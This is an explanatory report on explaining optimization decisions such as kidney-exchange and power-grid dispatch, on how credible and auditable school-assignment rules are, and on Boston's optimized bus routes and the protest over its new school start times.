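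The result holds even when every variable is yes-or-no and only the numbers in one constraint may change. It also means that a fast solver for the original problem doesn't guarantee a fast way to explain its plans. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fast method can always find a weak explanation whose change is within a fixed factor of the smallest possible.

To see what was possible in practice, the researchers used knapsack problems, in which the program chooses the cheapest items that together meet a required weight. They asked 960 questions about problems with 10 to 40 items, such as what would have led the program to choose a particular item. The weights could change by up to 5%:

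| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Found the smallest explanation | 668 |
| Showed that no explanation existed within the permitted changes | 250 |
| Ran out of time after ten hours | 42 |

The explanations changed the weights by only about 0.25% on average, so many of the rejected items had come very close to being selected. The program could handle larger problems when few inputs could change. It found an explanation for 22 of 44 routing problems with 45 to 262 locations, taking 15 seconds on average. Five of the 22 needed no change because an equally good route already had the desired property.

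A national kidney exchange is far larger than a forty-item problem, but answering H1's question about a single weight would still take only one more run of the optimizer, which such an exchange could do easily. Counterfactual explanations become very hard to find when constraints may change.

Linear programs are easier, at least for relative explanations. Kurtz and colleagues show that finding these explanations is NP-hard in general but tractable if the inputs for different variables can change independently and certain other conditions hold. They tested this on a standard collection of linear programs. For medium-sized problems, finding an explanation took about half a second, as did solving the original problem. In one group of large problems, finding an explanation took about 11 seconds and solving the original problem took about 8.

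The case study used food data from the World Food Programme. Relative explanations took less than five seconds to compute, while searches for weak and strong ones often reached the ten-minute limit. Those searches were also numerically unstable, and changing the solver's settings could produce a significantly different answer. Some answers failed a later check.

### Electricity markets

Grid operators face questions much like H1's when they pass over a cheap generator for a more expensive one. In Britain, these decisions are called "skips", and the operator publishes reasons for its choices. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025) answers these questions by finding the smallest change in electricity demand that would have led the optimizer to use the skipped generator.

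In one small example, the cheapest of five generators runs at 234 megawatts out of a possible 500 because several power lines are full. A user asks why it didn't produce at least 400. For that to happen, demand at one location would have had to be 190 megawatts instead of 140. This change relieves one of the full lines, but not the one with the highest shadow price, so someone who relied on shadow prices might have investigated the wrong line.

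Fritz and Bukhsh also tested larger networks. On one with 300 connection points, two standard methods answered none of 200 questions within ten minutes each. A shortcut answered all 200, taking 6.6 seconds on average for each. It used 5,000 earlier solutions to identify which limits were always reached and which never were, and assumed this would stay the same.

The shortcut did not always find the smallest change. On a network with 30 connection points, its changes averaged 21% of peak demand, compared with 6% for the best exact method. An owner who saw only the larger figure would think their generator had been much further from being selected than it was.

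### Contrastive explanations in planning

Automated planning is the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, such as a robot's route. Researchers in this field use contrastive explanations, which answer "why this plan and not that one?" Korikov describes a method by Brandao and Magazzeni for explaining routes. The user supplies a complete alternative route, and the program finds the smallest change in travel costs that would make that route the shortest.

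Korikov and colleagues briefly mention another approach, which is to describe what all the alternative plans have in common. In the twelve-pair pool, every plan that includes H1 leaves out pairs 2, 3 and 4, and none has more than seven transplants. This explanation needs no imaginary bonus and shows who would lose out if H1 were included. But H1 might work out who those patients are, so a scheme would probably have to give the numbers without identifying the pairs.

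Kurtz and colleagues recommend a similar what-if analysis alongside counterfactual explanations. The operator forces the requested outcome, solves the problem again and reports the loss. H1 would learn that inclusion would have reduced the total from 10 to 7, which is probably easier to understand than a bonus of 3.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

An operator can mislead people with explanations that are all correct. In the twelve-pair pool, the operator could attribute H1's result to the shared bonus, which the committee set, or to the cap on cycle length, which suits the hospitals. It could also point to H1's short wait. Each answer directs the complaint at somebody different.

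Even a fixed measure of distance may not determine which counterfactual explanation to give. Engelhardt and colleagues explain a ten-item knapsack problem by finding, for each rejected item, the smallest change that would have included it. For three of the items, the program found slightly different changes of the same total size that led to the same new plan, so any of these changes would have explained all three items equally well.

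Before it runs the optimizer, the scheme can limit this freedom by publishing which inputs may change and how it measures distance. It can also let the person asking for an explanation choose the inputs, as Kurtz and colleagues suggest for suppliers who know which prices they can change.

An auditor can check an explanation more easily than the operator can find one. To check a weak explanation, the auditor solves the problem twice with the changed inputs, once normally and once allowing only favoured plans. The two best scores should be equal. To check a strong explanation, the auditor also finds the best plan outside the favoured set, which must score lower. With a shared bonus of 2, the best plans with and without H1 both score 10, so the explanation is weak but not strong.

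But these checks don't show that the change is the smallest possible. A shared bonus of 50 would pass both checks and would make H1's case look hopeless. When only H1's own weight may change, the formula gives the exact threshold. In other cases, the auditor needs a proof that no smaller change works, and producing one can be as hard as finding the explanation.

### Changes nobody could make

H1 cannot change the bonus, and nobody can register six years earlier than they did. Some explanations also require control over other people's choices. In the World Food Programme study, a supplier asks how to sell 50% more maize. The weak explanation is to cut the price of maize by 1.1% and raise the price of wheat by 26.2%, but a supplier who sells only maize does not set the price of wheat.

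Limiting the search to changes that people can make may leave no explanation, as happened with 250 of the knapsack questions. That can still be informative. If a scheme puts the total number of transplants first and uses points only to break ties, no number of points would have included H1 in the twelve-pair pool. H1 should hear this plainly, because the only useful response would be to challenge the ranking of the goals.

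Korikov and colleagues argue that people can use an explanation for more than changing their circumstances. A patient might get a second opinion on a medical score, or object that the scheme shouldn't use the score at all. Both are possible even if the patient can't change the score. If H1 is 150 points short and the scheme has missed a past organ donation worth 150, the explanation shows that the error could have affected the result.

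### Other people's data

The smallest change that would reverse a decision may not involve the person asking about it. In the ten-item knapsack problem, the explanation for one rejected item changed only the weights of the three items the program had chosen. If the items were patients, the operator would be telling the rejected patient how much less the chosen patients would have had to matter for the decision to change.

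If the operator told H1 that a withdrawal by the donor in pair 3 would have led to a transplant, H1 would learn that a particular stranger's kidney was decisive. Korikov and colleagues change only the asker's own weight, partly to protect other people's privacy and partly because they think an explanation about somebody else's characteristics has limited value.

This protection leaves out part of the reason for H1's outcome, which also depended on the other pairs. An explanation that mentions only H1's weight could give the impression that H1 simply scored too low, when the same score might have been enough with different partners. The operator can reduce this problem by adding that including H1 would have meant three fewer transplants overall. An auditor with access to everyone's records can check that figure without showing those records to H1.

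### Taking the objective for granted

An explanation can be accurate even if the rule it describes is bad. In the summer of 2023, the operator of the US lung allocation system could have told a type O patient exactly how many points short they were without revealing the flaw in the rating scale.

Korikov and colleagues accept this limit. They consider whether a weight is fair an important question outside the scope of explaining a decision, but note that an explanation can prompt people to ask it. In H1's case, the threshold of 3 shows how many transplants the scheme would have had to give up, and a debate about the objective could reasonably start there.

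Individual explanations could help with rule-level oversight if someone collected them. A scheme could calculate the threshold for every patient left out, using one more run for each, and group the results by blood type or antibody level. A committee could then see which groups narrowly missed out and which had almost no chance under the objective. It would have to compare thresholds carefully, because H1 and H2 each have a threshold of 3, but a single plan can include both patients by giving up four transplants in total.

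Ties need a different kind of explanation, because if a plan with H1 was already optimal, the smallest change is no change. Korikov and colleagues exclude such cases because the only explanation would be an arbitrary detail of the algorithm. Kurtz and colleagues suggest giving a reason based on a secondary criterion, but this is honest only if the scheme actually used that criterion. If the scheme used a lottery, the explanation should mention the lottery.

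Researchers still know little about whether these explanations help the people who receive them. The experiments by Kurtz, Engelhardt, Fritz and their colleagues measure computing time and the size of the changes, not whether anyone understood the explanations or used them to correct a mistake.

Kurtz and colleagues (2024) describe a case that gives some indirect evidence. When Netherlands Railways used optimization to plan a new timetable for 2006, employees objected that the first work schedules were boring because every day was much the same. They accepted new schedules after the planners took variety into account and explained the result better. Because the planners changed both the schedules and the explanation, the case cannot show that a better explanation of the original schedules would have been enough.

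## School choice and rules that families can check

A family whose child is not admitted to a school can often check part of the decision by comparing the child's priority with the priorities of the pupils who were admitted. How much this comparison proves depends on the assignment rule and on what the district publishes.

Sirguiado and Xie (2026), in *Credibility in School Choice*, cite research that found at least one centralized school assignment system in 60% of countries with more than two million residents. In these systems, families submit ranked lists of schools, and each school has a priority order for pupils, which may depend on siblings, distance, test scores or a lottery.

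### Three pupils and three schools

Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one seat each, and Ana, Ben and Cy apply:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's list | Y | X | Z |
| Ben's list | X | Y | Z |
| Cy's list | X | Y | Z |
| X's priorities | Ana | Cy | Ben |
| Y's priorities | Ben | Ana | Cy |

(Z's priorities make no difference here.) Deferred acceptance, in which no place is final until the rejections stop, takes five steps here:

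1. Ana applies to Y. Ben and Cy apply to X, which holds Cy and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to Y, which holds Ben and rejects Ana.
3. Ana applies to X, which holds Ana and rejects Cy.
4. Cy applies to Y, which keeps Ben and rejects Cy.
5. Cy applies to Z, which has a free seat.

Ana goes to X, Ben to Y and Cy to Z. In a large city, a chain of rejections like this could run through a great many pupils, and no family could retrace it. They don't need to, because cutoffs summarize the result. A school's cutoff is the priority of the lowest-ranked pupil it admitted. X and Y each admitted only the pupil they rank first, so both cutoffs are first place, and each refusal has a short explanation:

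| Refusal | Pupil's place in the school's order | School's cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ana at Y | 2nd | 1st |
| Ben at X | 3rd | 1st |
| Cy at X | 2nd | 1st |
| Cy at Y | 3rd | 1st |

The district only has to publish one cutoff per school, however many pupils apply. Each pupil can then check whether they got the school they ranked highest among those whose cutoff they met. If they all did, the assignment is stable, meaning that no pupil prefers a school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority.

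Deferred acceptance always produces a stable assignment, and no other stable assignment gives any pupil a school they like better. It is also strategy-proof, so no pupil can get a better school by submitting a false list. (That guarantee fails if the district limits the length of the lists, as most do. London families, for example, can name at most six schools.)

Ana and Ben would both like to swap, because each would then have their first choice. Cy would still be at Z. But he would rather be at X, and X ranks him above Ben, so the swap would be unstable. Cy's priority at X keeps Ana and Ben from their first choices without getting him into X.

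### The Boston mechanism and top trading cycles

The Boston mechanism, also called immediate acceptance, works like deferred acceptance except that every admission is final at once. Ana gets Y and Cy gets X in the first round. Y is full by the time Ben applies, so he ends up at Z even though Y ranks him first. He would have got Y by listing it first. Ana would then have lost Y, and would have done better to list X first. If both had listed the schools this way, the result would have been the same as under deferred acceptance, but they would have had to guess what other families were doing.

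In top trading cycles, each school points to the pupil it ranks highest, and each pupil points to their favourite school. Pupils in a closed loop get the schools they point to, and the process repeats with everyone who is left. Here X points to Ana, Ana to Y, Y to Ben, and Ben to X, which closes a loop. Ana and Ben get their first choices, and Cy gets Z.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Cy | Who can complain about priorities |
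|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | X (2nd choice) | Y (2nd) | Z (3rd) | Nobody |
| Boston mechanism | Y (1st) | Z (3rd) | X (1st) | Ben, who outranks Ana at Y |
| Top trading cycles | Y (1st) | X (1st) | Z (3rd) | Cy, who outranks Ben at X |

A variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance also gives Ana and Ben their first choices. It lets pupils waive priorities that don't help them, such as Cy's at X. No pupil does worse than under ordinary deferred acceptance, but the variant is not strategy-proof.

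Cities changed their rules mainly so that families would no longer have to rank schools strategically. In 2003, New York City adopted a system designed by economists, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and other cities followed. In 2005, Boston replaced the mechanism named after it, partly because the mechanism had harmed families who didn't understand it. The city also considered top trading cycles, but Möller (2026) reports in *Transparent matching mechanisms* that the committee chose deferred acceptance because it thought "behind-the-scenes mechanized trading" would make the process less transparent.

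The Boston mechanism is still common. *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2023) lists Miami-Dade, Minneapolis and Seattle among the districts that use it. Its defenders can point out that it is efficient because, judged by the lists families submit, no other assignment would help one pupil without hurting another. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance* (2026) weakens this defence. As the number of pupils grows, the average pupil gets a school further down their list, at the same rate under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance, while the best achievable average rank stays constant. The comparison favours the Boston mechanism because it ignores that families may list schools strategically, though the mechanism may still place pupils better in a market of a particular size.

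Stability can also leave pupils worse off, as it does Ana and Ben. *Efficiency and Stability in Large Matching Markets* (Che and Tercieux, 2018) studies how the conflict between efficiency and stability changes with the size of the market. If pupils' tastes are unrelated, the conflict fades as the market grows. If pupils tend to want the same schools, deferred acceptance stays inefficient and top trading cycles stays unstable, however large the market. Most cities have some schools that nearly everyone wants, so stability probably does leave some pupils there worse off. These theorems are about random markets and don't give the number of pupils who lose out in any actual city. A district could use its own records to count the pupils who could move to a school they prefer without anyone else getting a worse one. In the example, two of the three pupils could.

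### Changes that nobody would notice

Suppose the district announces deferred acceptance, but an official who knows Ben's family quietly makes the swap. If each family sees only its own result, no family can tell. Ana and Ben have their first choices, which could have happened under deferred acceptance if Cy had never applied to X. Cy is at Z, where he would have been without the swap.

If the district publishes the full list of placements, Cy can see that Ben got a place at X. Cy knows that he asked for X and that X ranks him above Ben, so he can tell that the district did not follow its rule.

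Sirguiado and Xie call an assignment a safe deviation if it meets three conditions:

1. It differs from what the announced rule would have produced.
2. Every pupil can explain what they see, because some set of lists from the other pupils would have led the rule to produce it.
3. At least one pupil does better than under the rule.

A rule is credible if it never allows a safe deviation. One rule is more credible than another if the second allows a safe deviation whenever the first does. The researchers assume that pupils know everyone's priorities and the number of seats, but not one another's lists.

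When the full list of placements is public, deferred acceptance is the only stable rule that is credible. Any change that every pupil could explain would have to be stable, and deferred acceptance already gives each pupil the best school they could have in any stable assignment, so an official couldn't use such a change to favour anyone. This holds only if everybody sees the list. If Ana and Ben saw it and Cy didn't, an official could again make the swap undetected.

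The Boston mechanism is strictly less credible than deferred acceptance, regardless of what families can see. In the example, it should assign Ana to Y, Ben to Z and Cy to X. An official could help Ben by assigning him to Y, Ana to X and Cy to Z. Even if the pupils saw the full list of assignments, each could suppose that the others had ranked their assigned schools first.

Top trading cycles does better when families see only their own results. Ana has first claim on X, so the rule must give her X or something she likes more, and Ben has the same protection at Y. The only change that neither of them would detect is sending Ana to X and Ben to Y, which helps nobody. Sirguiado and Xie prove that, in general, top trading cycles and the efficiency-adjusted variant are strictly more credible than deferred acceptance under this condition.

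With full disclosure, the ranking reverses. Suppose Ana would accept only Y, and Cy only X. Top trading cycles would give Ana Y and Ben X, leaving Cy without a place. An official could instead give Cy X and Ben Y, leave Ana without a place, and publish the whole list. Ana would assume that Ben had wanted Y, where he outranks her. Ben would assume that Ana had wanted no school at all, so X went to Cy.

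Sirguiado and Xie believe that real systems are closer to showing families only their own results, which favours top trading cycles. If families see part of the list, neither rule is always more credible. Limits on list length don't change the rankings as long as pupils can name at least two schools.

Lotteries weaken the case for deferred acceptance further. Suppose X treats all three pupils as equal and draws lots, which put Ana first, Cy second and Ben third, but the district tells each pupil only their own place. If Cy then sees Ben at X, he can't prove anything, because Ben might have drawn first place. With hidden draws, deferred acceptance is not credible even if the full list is public. If every school treats all pupils as equal and holds its own lottery, top trading cycles is strictly more credible whatever families see. (If a single lottery covers every school, both rules amount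 to letting pupils choose in lottery order, so they are equally credible.)

Sirguiado and Xie advise districts that use deferred acceptance to publish enough about the lottery for pupils to verify their placements. *Making school choice lotteries transparent* (2025) recommends telling pupils their lottery numbers before they submit their ranked lists of schools, so that those with short lists can choose better. This would also prevent officials from assigning numbers after reading the lists, though pupils still wouldn't know one another's numbers.

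### Errors that help nobody

The third condition suits a study of favouritism, but it leaves out ordinary mistakes. If the district announces top trading cycles but a programming error skips the trade, Ana gets X and Ben gets Y. Even with the full list, each can assume that the other got the school they asked for.

Möller counts such mistakes as well as favours, and calls a rule transparent if somebody could detect every deviation from it. Very few rules qualify, and he proves that a strategy-proof rule that is stable or efficient does so only if it amounts to letting pupils choose one after another. Other rules fall short to different degrees. A deviation from deferred acceptance is undetectable exactly when its result is also stable, so families can rely on a stable result even if they can't be sure which stable procedure the district ran. But a district that announces an efficient rule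 can often produce an inefficient result without anyone noticing, as with the skipped trade.

Möller's main results about deferred acceptance also hold if pupils see only their own priority scores, their own placements and the cutoffs. If an official made the swap, X's cutoff would fall to third place, and Cy, who is second, would know something was wrong without seeing Ben's name.

That works only if the cutoffs are true. The official could make the swap and still publish first place as the cutoff for both X and Y. Ana and Ben could each see that they had not met it, but they both gained from the swap, so they would have little reason to complain.

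*Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, by Rustamdjan Hakimov and Madhav Raghavan, separates two doubts a pupil might have: whether the district computed the placement correctly, and whether it used the promised procedure at all. The district can settle the first by publishing cutoffs or by having pupils apply to one school at a time and learn from each response. To settle the second, it needs to do both. In a seminar summary, Hakimov describes the combination as ruling out even a corrupt official who switches the rule or gives out false information. A laboratory experiment strongly supported both solutions. However, applying to one school at a time would take longer than submitting a list, and families would have to keep responding.

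### Families that compare notes

Families can also check an assignment together. Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *Auditability in School Choice*, ask how many pupils would have to pool what they know to expose any deviation from the announced rule. Two are enough under the Boston mechanism, but deferred acceptance and top trading cycles can require every applicant.

To see why, suppose Cy lists Z first. Deferred acceptance should then give everyone their first choice, but the district sends Ana to X and Ben to Y. Ana and Ben couldn't prove the error by comparing lists, because if Cy had applied to X, the resulting chain of rejections would have led to the same assignments. Ana and Cy couldn't prove it either, because Ben might have listed Y first. The three could prove it only by comparing all their lists. In a city with 10,000 applicants, even 9,999 of them comparing lists might be unable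 to prove an error.

Under the Boston mechanism, if the official gave Ben a seat at Y and sent Ana to X, the two families could detect the broken rule by talking to each other. Ana listed Y first and Ben listed it second, so if Y still had a seat for Ben in the second round, that seat should have gone to Ana in the first.

This result and the finding that the Boston mechanism is less credible apply to different situations. Under the Boston mechanism, a pupil working alone can't rule out much, because lists the pupil hasn't seen could account for almost any placement. Once two pupils share their lists, they can rule out most of those explanations. Feng and Liu (2024), in *Informational Size in School Choice*, find that the Boston mechanism has a similar advantage for predicting a place. With four pupils and four one-seat schools, a pupil called Dave can be sure of his first choice under the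 Boston mechanism if he knows the first choices of the other three. If pupils instead choose in a fixed order and Dave is last, he needs to know six choices: one from the first pupil, two from the second and three from the third.

The Boston mechanism does have these advantages, but Ben would still lose his seat at Y if he listed schools honestly. An auditor with access to every list, the priorities and the lottery draws can also rerun deferred acceptance and compare the results, so families don't have to pool their information themselves. The number of families who would have to cooperate therefore matters most where no such auditor exists.

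### Reserved seats

Cutoffs are harder to use when a school reserves some seats for particular groups. In 2025, a family in Shenzhen reportedly discovered that a reserved high-school seat they thought their daughter should have received had gone to an ineligible pupil from her middle school. *Verifiable affirmative action in centralized school admissions* (Hu and Zhang, 2025) uses the case to introduce the problem of checking which kind of seat each pupil received.

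Chinese cities typically reserve at least half the places at high schools for pupils from particular middle schools, and publish separate cutoffs for open and reserved seats. Suppose a school's open cutoff is 620 points, and its cutoff for seats reserved for one middle school is 590. A pupil admitted from that middle school with 605 points must have a reserved seat. A classmate admitted with 640 meets both cutoffs, so nobody can tell from the cutoffs which kind of seat she has, or check how the school used its reserve.

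The district can fix this by announcing whether all pupils who meet both cutoffs count as holding reserved seats or open ones. Hu and Zhang prove that only two ways of choosing pupils make this check work for everyone, apart from variants with the same outcomes. They prefer the one that gives a reserved seat only to a pupil who could not get an open one. The more obvious method, filling the seats in a fixed order, does not make the check work for everyone once there are more than two groups of pupils.

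Hu and Zhang assume that the published cutoffs are true. Their check also might not have helped the Shenzhen family, because if a school wrongly treats a pupil as eligible and the pupil's score is high enough, the result can still match the cutoffs.

Sirguiado and Xie compare two ways to reserve seats. A minority reserve gives a group priority for certain seats but releases any it doesn't fill. A majority quota caps the number of majority pupils, which can leave seats empty. If families see the placements of minority pupils but not those of other majority pupils, a reserve is strictly more credible than the matching quota. It also never leaves any pupil worse off than the quota would.

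### Errors and favours in practice

The best-known failures arose outside the matching procedure. A grading-system error affected more than 100 applicants to Boston's selective exam schools in 2019 and 2020. Some missed out on places they had earned, while others got in without being eligible. A tutor found the error by noticing that a pupil's grades didn't match the official admissions score. An external audit followed, but in 2023 the district misinformed dozens of pupils about their eligibility to apply.

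In 2020, a new computer system in Gothenburg, Sweden, miscalculated distances to schools, and nearly 450 pupils received the wrong placement. In both cities, the matching program could have followed its rule perfectly while using the wrong scores or distances. Every placement would then have agreed with the cutoffs, so nobody could have found the error by checking the full list.

In 2015, school officials in Washington, D.C., approved seven requests from politically connected families to bypass the school lottery. In 2017, after this had become public, a new chancellor bypassed the same lottery to place his daughter. In Huaihua, China, an official got more than 200 ineligible pupils into public primary schools between 2017 and 2020.

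Grigoryan and Möller report that the inspector general of Chicago's school board audited more than 18,200 elementary admissions for 2016–17, and nearly 6,900 failed. In some of these cases, the school may only have kept poor records. But investigators interviewed 30 principals and found that many didn't know all the rules, which were scattered across several documents. Others knew the rules and broke them, including one who improperly admitted her four children, a niece and a nephew.

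A better matching rule would have prevented few of these cases. Families could have caught some of the errors if they had seen the data the district held about their own children, such as grades, distances, priority groups and lottery numbers. The Boston tutor needed only this kind of data. Showing families their own data exposes nobody else's, so there seems to be no good reason to withhold it. It does little against favours, though, because a family will not report an official who changed the data to help them. Those cases need an auditor who can compare placements with the evidence behind them.

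### False claims

Families, like officials, can cheat. Schools in England have withdrawn offers after finding false addresses, and the Indian city of Ahmedabad cancelled places reserved for low-income families after finding false income claims. Checking every claim is expensive, so a district might check only those of pupils it is about to admit.

Suppose that in this example X ranks Cy above Ben only because Cy's family gave a false address. Cy ends up at Z, where the address doesn't matter, so nobody checks it and the family gains nothing from the false claim. Without that claim, X would have held Ben at the start, Ana would have stayed at Y, and both would have had their first choices.

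In *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice*, Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues (2026) propose checking claims while deferred acceptance is running. Each time a school chooses among applicants, it checks a claim only if the answer could decide whether the claimant gets in. Suppose three pupils compete for two seats. The pupil with the highest ordinary priority also claims a sibling at the school, the pupil with the lowest claims a stronger entitlement, and the third makes no claim. The highest-priority pupil gets a seat whether or not the sibling exists, so the school needs to check only the lowest-priority pupil's claim.

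This provably gives the same placements as checking every claim in advance. In simulations with honest claims, it took about one check per pupil, 76.3% fewer than checking everything. Pupils have no reason to lie about their lists or entitlements. The proofs assume that checks are always accurate and that a pupil who makes a false claim loses all special priority at that school. A real district would also have to pause the procedure for each check or have the documents ready beforehand.

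### San Francisco

San Francisco introduced a version of top trading cycles in 2011. Families could rank as many of the district's schools as they wanted. At elementary schools, siblings had the highest priority, followed by children from areas where the schools had the lowest test scores. The district wanted to reduce racial isolation, give families fair access to good schools, and be transparent at every stage. In December 2018, the school board concluded that segregation had increased instead and voted to replace the system.

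For *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi interviewed 13 parents, read online discussions and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. The priority for children from disadvantaged areas worked very well by the usual measure, as 96% of those who had it got their first choice, compared with 58% of other children. But the children with priority enrolled in schools where an average of 45.0% of third graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57.2% for other children.

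The procedure could only match families to schools they listed, and some families could not list many. One parent without a car said that a suggested school, three blocks uphill, was too far to take a kindergartner with special needs in the rain. Families with the priority ranked 5.5 schools on average, compared with 11.6 for other families. Those with shorter lists may have been confident of getting a place or had less time to visit schools. Applicant pools were also divided by race and income, so an efficient procedure reproduced that division in the schools.

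None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the procedure. Many families thought it was mostly or entirely random, although random numbers were used only to break ties. "It could be bingo in the background for all I know," one parent said. Some parents tried to outwit the system, although it was supposed to be safe to list their true preferences, and they gave one another contradictory advice. Most of those interviewed were well educated, and the researchers acknowledge that low-income, Black and Hispanic families were underrepresented.

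Sirguiado and Xie's results would favour San Francisco's choice of rule, because families mainly saw their own placements. But the theory assumes that families know the rule and can work out which results it could have produced. A parent who believes the system draws names at random would accept any result as consistent with a random draw. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) notes that people may also distrust an official assurance that honest ranking is safe. In Israel and Hungary, some applicants to strategy-proof systems ranked a degree course without a scholarship above the same course with one.

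The school board discovered the failure by comparing results with the district's aims. Checking individual placements could not have revealed it, because every pupil could have received the school the rule required while the schools became more segregated.

### How much to publish

A full list of placements makes deferred acceptance credible, but it shows everyone where each child goes to school. The list alone isn't enough for Cy, who must also know that Ben has lower priority at X. If priorities depend on disability or family income, publishing them would reveal details that families have good reason to keep private.

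Governments differ in how much they publish about admissions. Hu and Zhang report that India publishes the names of successful applicants and the cutoffs for each category. Brazil publishes cutoffs, and some of its universities add profiles of the pupils they admit. Some Chinese cities publish only cutoffs, while others also publish profiles of those who got reserved seats.

Cryptography might eventually allow more checking with less disclosure. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes how an organizer could prove that a matching rule is stable without revealing the rule. Such a proof would not have helped in Gothenburg, where the distances were wrong.

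For most districts, the sensible compromise is to publish cutoffs, show each family its own data, and give an independent auditor everything, including the lottery draws. This names no child and gives families most of the protection that deferred acceptance can offer. The auditor is essential because the families best placed to notice a false cutoff benefit from it, and so have little reason to report it.

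If a district publishes only each family's own result, the argument for deferred acceptance is weaker, because top trading cycles and the efficiency-adjusted variant are then harder to abuse for favouritism and can also place pupils better. The district would have to accept that some pupils will lose a seat to someone with lower priority, and whether that matters depends on what the priority is for. If Cy has a brother at X, his family can reasonably object to seeing Ben there. If Cy was ahead of Ben only because of a lottery, it is much harder to justify keeping Ana and Ben out of their first choices to protect a place that Cy was never going to get.

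## School buses and start times in Boston, San Francisco and Louisville

The cost of busing pupils to school depends heavily on when each school opens. Boston, San Francisco and Louisville all used optimizers to plan bus routes or start times. Boston's bus routes worked, but protests stopped its new start times. San Francisco kept its new start times. In Louisville, some children got home near 10 p.m. on the first day of school.

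### Why start times and bus routes are one problem

A school bus usually carries pupils for one school at a time, but it can serve several schools in a morning if they open at different times. Suppose three schools each need ten buses. If all three open at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses. If they open at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and a bus can finish one run and start the next within the hour, ten are enough. Moving the 7:30 school to 8:30 would double the fleet to 20.

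According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), parents and staff preferred starts between 8:00 and 8:30, but Boston's 125 public schools opened at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that they could share buses.

Spreading the buses evenly over the three start times does not minimize the number needed, because each bus also has to get from one school to the next. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin tested this on an artificial district in *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019). An even spread required 151 buses. Letting an optimizer choose which of the three times each school opened reduced the number to 136, and letting the middle group open at any five-minute mark between 8:00 and 9:00 reduced it to 134.

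### Boston's bus routes

Boston's staff used to plan routes by hand, so they could hardly estimate what a different timetable would cost. The district held a competition for a better method, and Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, who were at MIT, won it. Their program works in four steps:

1. It assigns pupils to stops, using as few stops as possible within each pupil's walking limit. A pupil who needs collection at home has only one permitted stop.
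2. It builds trips for each school. Starting from a random stop, it keeps adding whichever stop lengthens the trip least, until the bus is full or the ride too long. After many such attempts, an integer program picks the best combination of trips.
3. It prepares several sets of routes for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides.
4. It chooses one set per school for the city as a whole, then links the trips into a daily schedule for each bus.

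The choice in the last step helps because one school's best routes may be hard to combine with another's. In tests, giving the program two sets of routes per school improved its results by 20% compared with using only each school's best set.

Boston's hand-made plan used 650 buses, and the routing program's plan used 530. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year, to make the change smoother. That saved almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Route Fifty (2019) reported that staff ran the program each summer and then changed routes by hand during the year.

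### Boston's new start times

The team next used the program to choose start times. Planning complete routes for every possible timetable would have taken far too long, so they used an estimate built from two kinds of cost:

```
minimize    Σ c(S, t)  +  Σ c(S, t, S′, t′)
```

The first sum adds up how undesirable each start time *t* is for its school *S*. The second adds up, for each pair of schools, how badly their bus trips fit together at their two start times. Weights in these terms set the balance between the district's aims.

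The program repeatedly picks a few schools at random and finds the best times for them while the others stay fixed. If it changes *n* schools at a time, it stops at a timetable that no change to *n* or fewer schools would improve. Changing more schools at once could still produce a better one. The district chose a scenario labelled "Optimal", but the method could not prove that it was optimal.

After a consultation that began in 2016, the district settled on four aims. It wanted fewer high school pupils to start before 8:00 and fewer elementary pupils to leave after 4:00. It also wanted to give priority to schools with many special education pupils, and to spend transport savings in classrooms. It intended to do all this equitably. The proposed timetable did well by these standards:

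| | Existing times | Proposed times |
|---|---|---|
| High school pupils starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |

Bertsimas and colleagues also argued that the existing start times were unfair. A 1990 policy had divided schools into three groups that were supposed to rotate through the start times every five years, but the district never enforced it. Elementary schools tended to start later in richer neighbourhoods (the correlation with household income was 0.78), and poorer high school pupils were more likely to start before 7:30. The high school difference is clearer evidence of unfairness than the elementary one, because later elementary starts also mean later finishes, which the district was trying to reduce.

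The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) describes the district's own analysis of start times by race. White pupils were the only group whose most common start time was between 8:00 and 9:00, and only 39% of them started then. Under the new plan, about 54% of pupils in every major racial and ethnic group would start between those hours.

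### The vote and the protest

On December 6, 2017, the School Committee unanimously approved a policy that future timetables should pursue these aims. The district published each school's new start time the next day, so families learned what the aims meant for them only after the vote. Under the plan, 84% of the schools would have new start times, and 17 elementary schools would start at least two hours earlier or later than before.

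WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that the Henderson School in Dorchester was due to move its start time from 8:30 to 7:15. Some parents faced a shift from 9:30 to 7:15, or had children at different schools on as many as three bus schedules. Early starts meant dismissal at 1:15 or 1:55. Afternoon care for two children at one YMCA cost over $700 a month, about a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. An online petition gathered nearly 9,000 signatures.

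Parents also objected to the consultation, which had reached about 10,000 people and included 17 community meetings. According to an article in the Bay State Banner, officials had asked parents about later starts for high schools but not about earlier starts for elementary schools. Many who supported the later high school starts did not know that elementary schools would start earlier as part of the same plan.

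Civil rights groups rejected the claim that the proposed times were equitable. Lawyers for Civil Rights, the Boston NAACP and a community council wrote in their *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times* that over two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils, and almost 80% of Asian ones, would move to unpopular start times before 8:00 or after 9:00.

This is compatible with the 54% figure because the district counted all pupils and the groups counted only elementary ones. If half of all pupils were in elementary schools and 30% of those started between 8:00 and 9:00, the overall share would be 54% as long as 78% of older pupils also started then. An average over all grades could therefore hide a gain for teenagers that came at young children's expense. The parents' group QUEST made a similar objection in *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times*, reading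 the analysis as a loss of these popular times for families of every race.

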